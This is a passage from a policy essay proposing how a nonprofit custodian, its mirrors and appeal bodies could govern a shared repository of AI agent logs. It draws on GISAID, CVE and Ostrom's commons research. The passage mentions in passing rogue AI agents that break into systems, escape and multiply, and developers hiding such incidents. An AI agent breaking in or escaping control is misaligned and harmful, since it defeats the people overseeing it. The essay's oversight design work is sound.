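Nobody could buy an intergovernmental body, and victims in small countries would have some say in how it worked. Creating one would take years, judging by the pathogen talks at the WHO, and it would have trouble examining a member state's own agents. A large country could also stay out, as the United States has done with those talks.

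The three public sequence archives, GenBank and its European and Japanese partners, come closest to a federation of mirrored stores. No single government can erase the sequences they share. Think Global Health criticises their "near-total lack of governance". That lack does little harm to an archive that lets everyone download everything, but it would be dangerous for restricted agent logs, because a thief would target whichever store had the weakest security.

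That leaves an independent nonprofit, though GISAID shows that a nonprofit can also be secretive about its money and unaccountable to its users. Members of the CVE program's board set up a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, on 16 April 2025, arguing that a service the whole world relies on should not depend on a single government (CVE Foundation, 2025). *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, also called for broader funding. But Surý, writing on a European internet mailing list, doubted that people would trust a new body just for having "CVE" in its name. He added that replacing one American organisation with another might be a poor choice at the time.

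A nonprofit should probably run the repository under one set of rules, with public institutions in several countries holding copies. The nonprofit could then investigate any single government or company, and the institutions could keep the repository running if the nonprofit failed.

Pathoplexus, a scientist-run virus database, offers a starting point. It is a nonprofit association with members in 14 countries, and it says that running almost entirely on donations and volunteers keeps it independent of larger players. Emma Hodcroft, one of its founders, says in *New, scientist-run virus database vows to be transparently run* (2025) that its values are "supposed to live on beyond any single person". An association can secure this by writing its values into statutes that its officers cannot change alone. Volunteers would not be enough for a repository of agent artifacts, because someone must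 be available at any hour to respond when a submission contains a stolen password.

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed together for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. They included penalties that start small, monitors who answer to the users, cheap and quick ways to settle disputes, and a say for users in changing the rules.

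Users can't deplete a repository the way too many boats can empty the fisheries she studied, but they can make contributors unwilling to deposit. Her findings about trust and enforcement therefore apply better to repositories than her findings about how much each person may take.

A small first penalty would have suited the developer of outbreak.info, who lost his feed after letting his website go out of date. In the irrigation systems Ostrom studied, a farmer who took water out of turn often paid a small fine the first time. A small fine allows for honest mistakes and shows other users that somebody is watching. A custodian could begin with a warning, then limit the account, and close it only if the user kept breaking the rules.

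A list of grounds for suspension keeps a custodian from punishing critics under a vague duty such as GISAID's "best efforts to collaborate". Notice before suspension lets users correct the custodian's mistakes, such as blaming them for someone else's website, before they lose access to the data.

An appeal offers little protection if the custodian chooses who hears it. GISAID's Compliance Board may decline a case, and in the outbreak.info dispute it seems to have reviewed its own decision. Afrika-Verein's *Statutes AV* (2026), the rules of a German business association, offer more protection. They list examples of grounds for exclusion and let the member comment before a decision. The member then has two weeks to appeal and remains a member until the association decides. These rights cover only members, so a repository would have to extend them to every user.

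Published accounts let contributors see who pays the custodian, and so whom it might hesitate to investigate. They should include contracts as well as totals. The CVE board, for example, knows that its program is funded but not on what terms. CISA has proposed counting the conflicts of interest that the CVE program finds and resolves. That count would be useful to publish, but the proposal has no deadlines, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

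Guaranteed feeds would protect people who never open an account, such as health officials who relied on Nextstrain's charts. The custodian would publish the conditions for a feed and supply anyone who met them. It should guarantee that the public service continues, not that a particular operator keeps running it, so that another can take over the feed if one breaks the rules.

Mirrors preserve a repository's existing records if it closes, but they don't supply new ones. A complete copy of the CVE list would have had no new flaws in it the next morning, and copies of the CDC's databases could not have filled in the missing months. The organisations that hold mirrors therefore need permission, software and staff to accept new deposits if the custodian stops taking them.

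Contributors also need the right to withdraw what they have deposited. GISAID and VirusTotal both take irrevocable licences, so a contributor who loses faith in the custodian can stop depositing but cannot take back earlier deposits. The right to withdraw gives a custodian a reason to keep its promises, especially after a change of management.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Suppose a hospital deposits an agent's log, later notices patients' names in it, and asks the custodian to delete the log. Three mirrors also hold copies. If the mirrors must delete whatever the custodian tells them to, they can't stop it from destroying evidence about a funder. If they can decide for themselves, one may refuse to delete the log, and the hospital will not get the withdrawal it was promised.

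A digital signature would solve part of this problem. The hospital would receive a secret key when it deposited the log, and the mirrors would delete the log only on a request signed with that key. The custodian could then neither order a deletion alone nor block one. The method fails if the hospital loses its key, or if a developer offers it money to withdraw the log. The custodian could keep a sealed copy for an open investigation, but the hospital should know about this exception before it deposits anything.

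Each mirror also gives thieves another place to try. If each store had an independent 2% chance of a serious theft in a year, four stores would have about an 8% chance of at least one. But mirrors reduce the risk of losing the collection when a store closes. If each store had an independent 5% chance of closing in a year, the chance of losing all four would be about one in 160,000. The risk would be higher if the stores rented computers from the same cloud company or answered to the same government. Wide copying is clearly worthwhile for hashes and public summaries, but two well-guarded stores may be better than four for working scaffolds and full logs.

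If a custodian warns a user two weeks before it may close their account, the user has that time to download everything. The Afrika-Verein handles a similar problem by letting its board bar a member from the association's facilities while the exclusion case continues. This is practical, but it takes away much of what the appeal was supposed to preserve. A better compromise for a repository is to close only the part of the account that seems to be leaking and leave the rest working.

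### A draft

The following rules combine an international association like Pathoplexus with the safeguards above. The numbers in them are starting points for negotiation.

1. The custodian is a nonprofit association. It may not sell the collection or give anyone exclusive use of it. Changing this rule requires three-quarters of the contributors, three-quarters of the users and the consent of every mirror.
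2. No funder may supply more than 20% of a year's income, and AI developers together may supply no more than 40%. The custodian publishes its accounts, funders and contracts.
3. Contributors, users and mirrors each elect three of the nine board members, who serve for at most six years.
4. The custodian may suspend a user only for resharing restricted material, sharing a login, lying about identity or purpose, using the material in an attack, or signing a false statement about deposits.
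5. It must first send its evidence and allow 14 days for a reply and a repair. If a leak is continuing, it may close the leaking part at once but must send its evidence within three days.
6. An outside arbitration institution appoints three people to hear appeals. They decide within 30 days, and their decision binds the custodian, which pays for the hearing.
7. Any free public monitoring service that meets the published conditions gets a feed. The custodian gives six months' notice before ending a feed for any reason except a breach. If it ends one for a breach, it offers the feed to another operator.
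8. A large AI developer with an account must search its agents' logs, deposit evidence of any break-in or escape, and sign a statement each year that it has done so. A developer that refuses loses bulk access but still receives warnings about its own systems.
9. At least three independent organisations in different countries hold up-to-date copies, with at least two of them holding the restricted material. If the custodian accepts no deposits for 14 days, they may take over.
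10. A contributor may withdraw a specimen by signed request. The custodian and mirrors delete it within 30 days, except for its hash, its dates and any sealed copy that an open investigation needs.

The statutes would also need to specify where the association is based. The European Virus Archive's *EVA AISBL statutes* (2024), which govern an international nonprofit in Brussels, let the Executive Board move the office within Belgium without a vote of the General Assembly. That is sensible for a change of building, but the members should vote on a move abroad, because it would change which courts could order the custodian to open its files.

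### A public tool accused of resharing

A free website with 40,000 visitors a month might chart sightings of rogue agents by country. It receives edited logs through a feed and has promised to show only totals. A hospital might then complain that anyone can rebuild its log by running many narrow searches on the site, much as GISAID said visitors could do with CoV-Spectrum.

The custodian checks on Monday, finds that the hospital is right, and stops sending logs that day. It continues to send totals, so the charts stay up. By Thursday the operator has the searches that exposed the log. She closes the search page, the custodian confirms the repair, and the logs resume. By contrast, GISAID's letter to CoV-Spectrum ended the whole agreement.

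The draft works less well if she denies the leak. The custodian may have traced the copies through hidden marks in the data, as GISAID said it did with the feed that apparently belonged to COG-UK. Showing her the marks could allow her, or anyone she tells, to remove them from future copies, but showing them only to the appeal panel means she has to answer evidence she cannot examine. An expert chosen by both sides could look at the marks for her, but she would still have to rely on the expert's word.

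The panel may also be too slow. Even if she appeals as soon as she receives the evidence, she might not get a decision until 33 days after the closure. A rogue population that doubled every three days would grow about 2,000-fold in that time. The draft should provide for an emergency judge who can restore a feed within a day or two while the panel considers the case.

### A developer that takes and does not give

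Suppose a large developer has 40 staff accounts, searches the collection every day and has deposited nothing in two years. Its agents may be unusually well behaved, or it may be hiding what they did. The custodian cannot tell which from the empty deposit record, and a quota would not distinguish the two cases either.

The draft asks for a signed statement instead. A company with nothing to deposit can sign honestly and keep its access, but one that hides an incident has to lie in writing, and a victim's evidence might later expose the lie. If this requirement had existed in 2026, OpenAI could not truthfully have signed the statement in late August without depositing what it knew about the Medicare portal.

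But a developer may prefer to sign nothing. Suppose access is worth 10 units to it, of which 7 come from warnings about its own stolen keys and models. The custodian should not withhold those warnings, because that would endanger other people too. A developer that refuses to sign therefore loses only the other 3 units. If depositing would do it 5 units of harm through lawsuits and bad publicity, it will give up bulk access and deposit nothing.

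The farmers Ostrom studied could often watch each other's water gates, which made cheating risky. Nobody outside a developer can watch its servers, so a private repository cannot enforce this duty by itself. It needs a law that lets inspectors check the servers. Without such a law, the custodian could at least publish a list of developers that have refused to sign, which would take little effort and somewhat damage those developers' reputations.

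### The sale of the host

The custodian may rent its computers from a hosting company such as Hugging Face, which another company may then buy. Under the draft, the buyer would get the computers but not the collection. The hosting contract should let the custodian leave without penalty after any change in the host's ownership.

Moving 500 terabytes of logs over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 46 days. The Hugging Face sale would leave enough time, because Nvidia announced it about four months before the earliest date it expects to complete it. The CVE program's users had one day's notice, which would be enough to move about 2% of such a collection. Up-to-date mirrors are therefore more important for a funding failure than for a sale.

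The new owner might still be able to read the logs before the custodian moved them. The custodian can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, but investigators would have to decrypt the logs on the host's machines to study them. The custodian should therefore run that work on its own computers from the start, even though this costs more than renting.

Despite the ban on a sale, a developer could also gain control by hiring the custodian's best staff, or by paying friendly organisations to register as contributors and users, the two groups that elect six of the nine board members. Giving votes only to organisations that have been active for two years would slow such a takeover. The mirrors' operators could still refuse to let the new board sell the collection, but they could not stop the board from quietly neglecting investigations of the developer that had installed it.

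A government could interfere through the law, without buying anything or winning any votes. A court in the custodian's country could order the custodian to hand over a log, or sanctions could forbid it to serve contributors in China. The association's statutes cannot override either. Mirrors abroad could keep the existing collection available, but they might have to stop exchanging new deposits with the custodian, which would split the repository in two.
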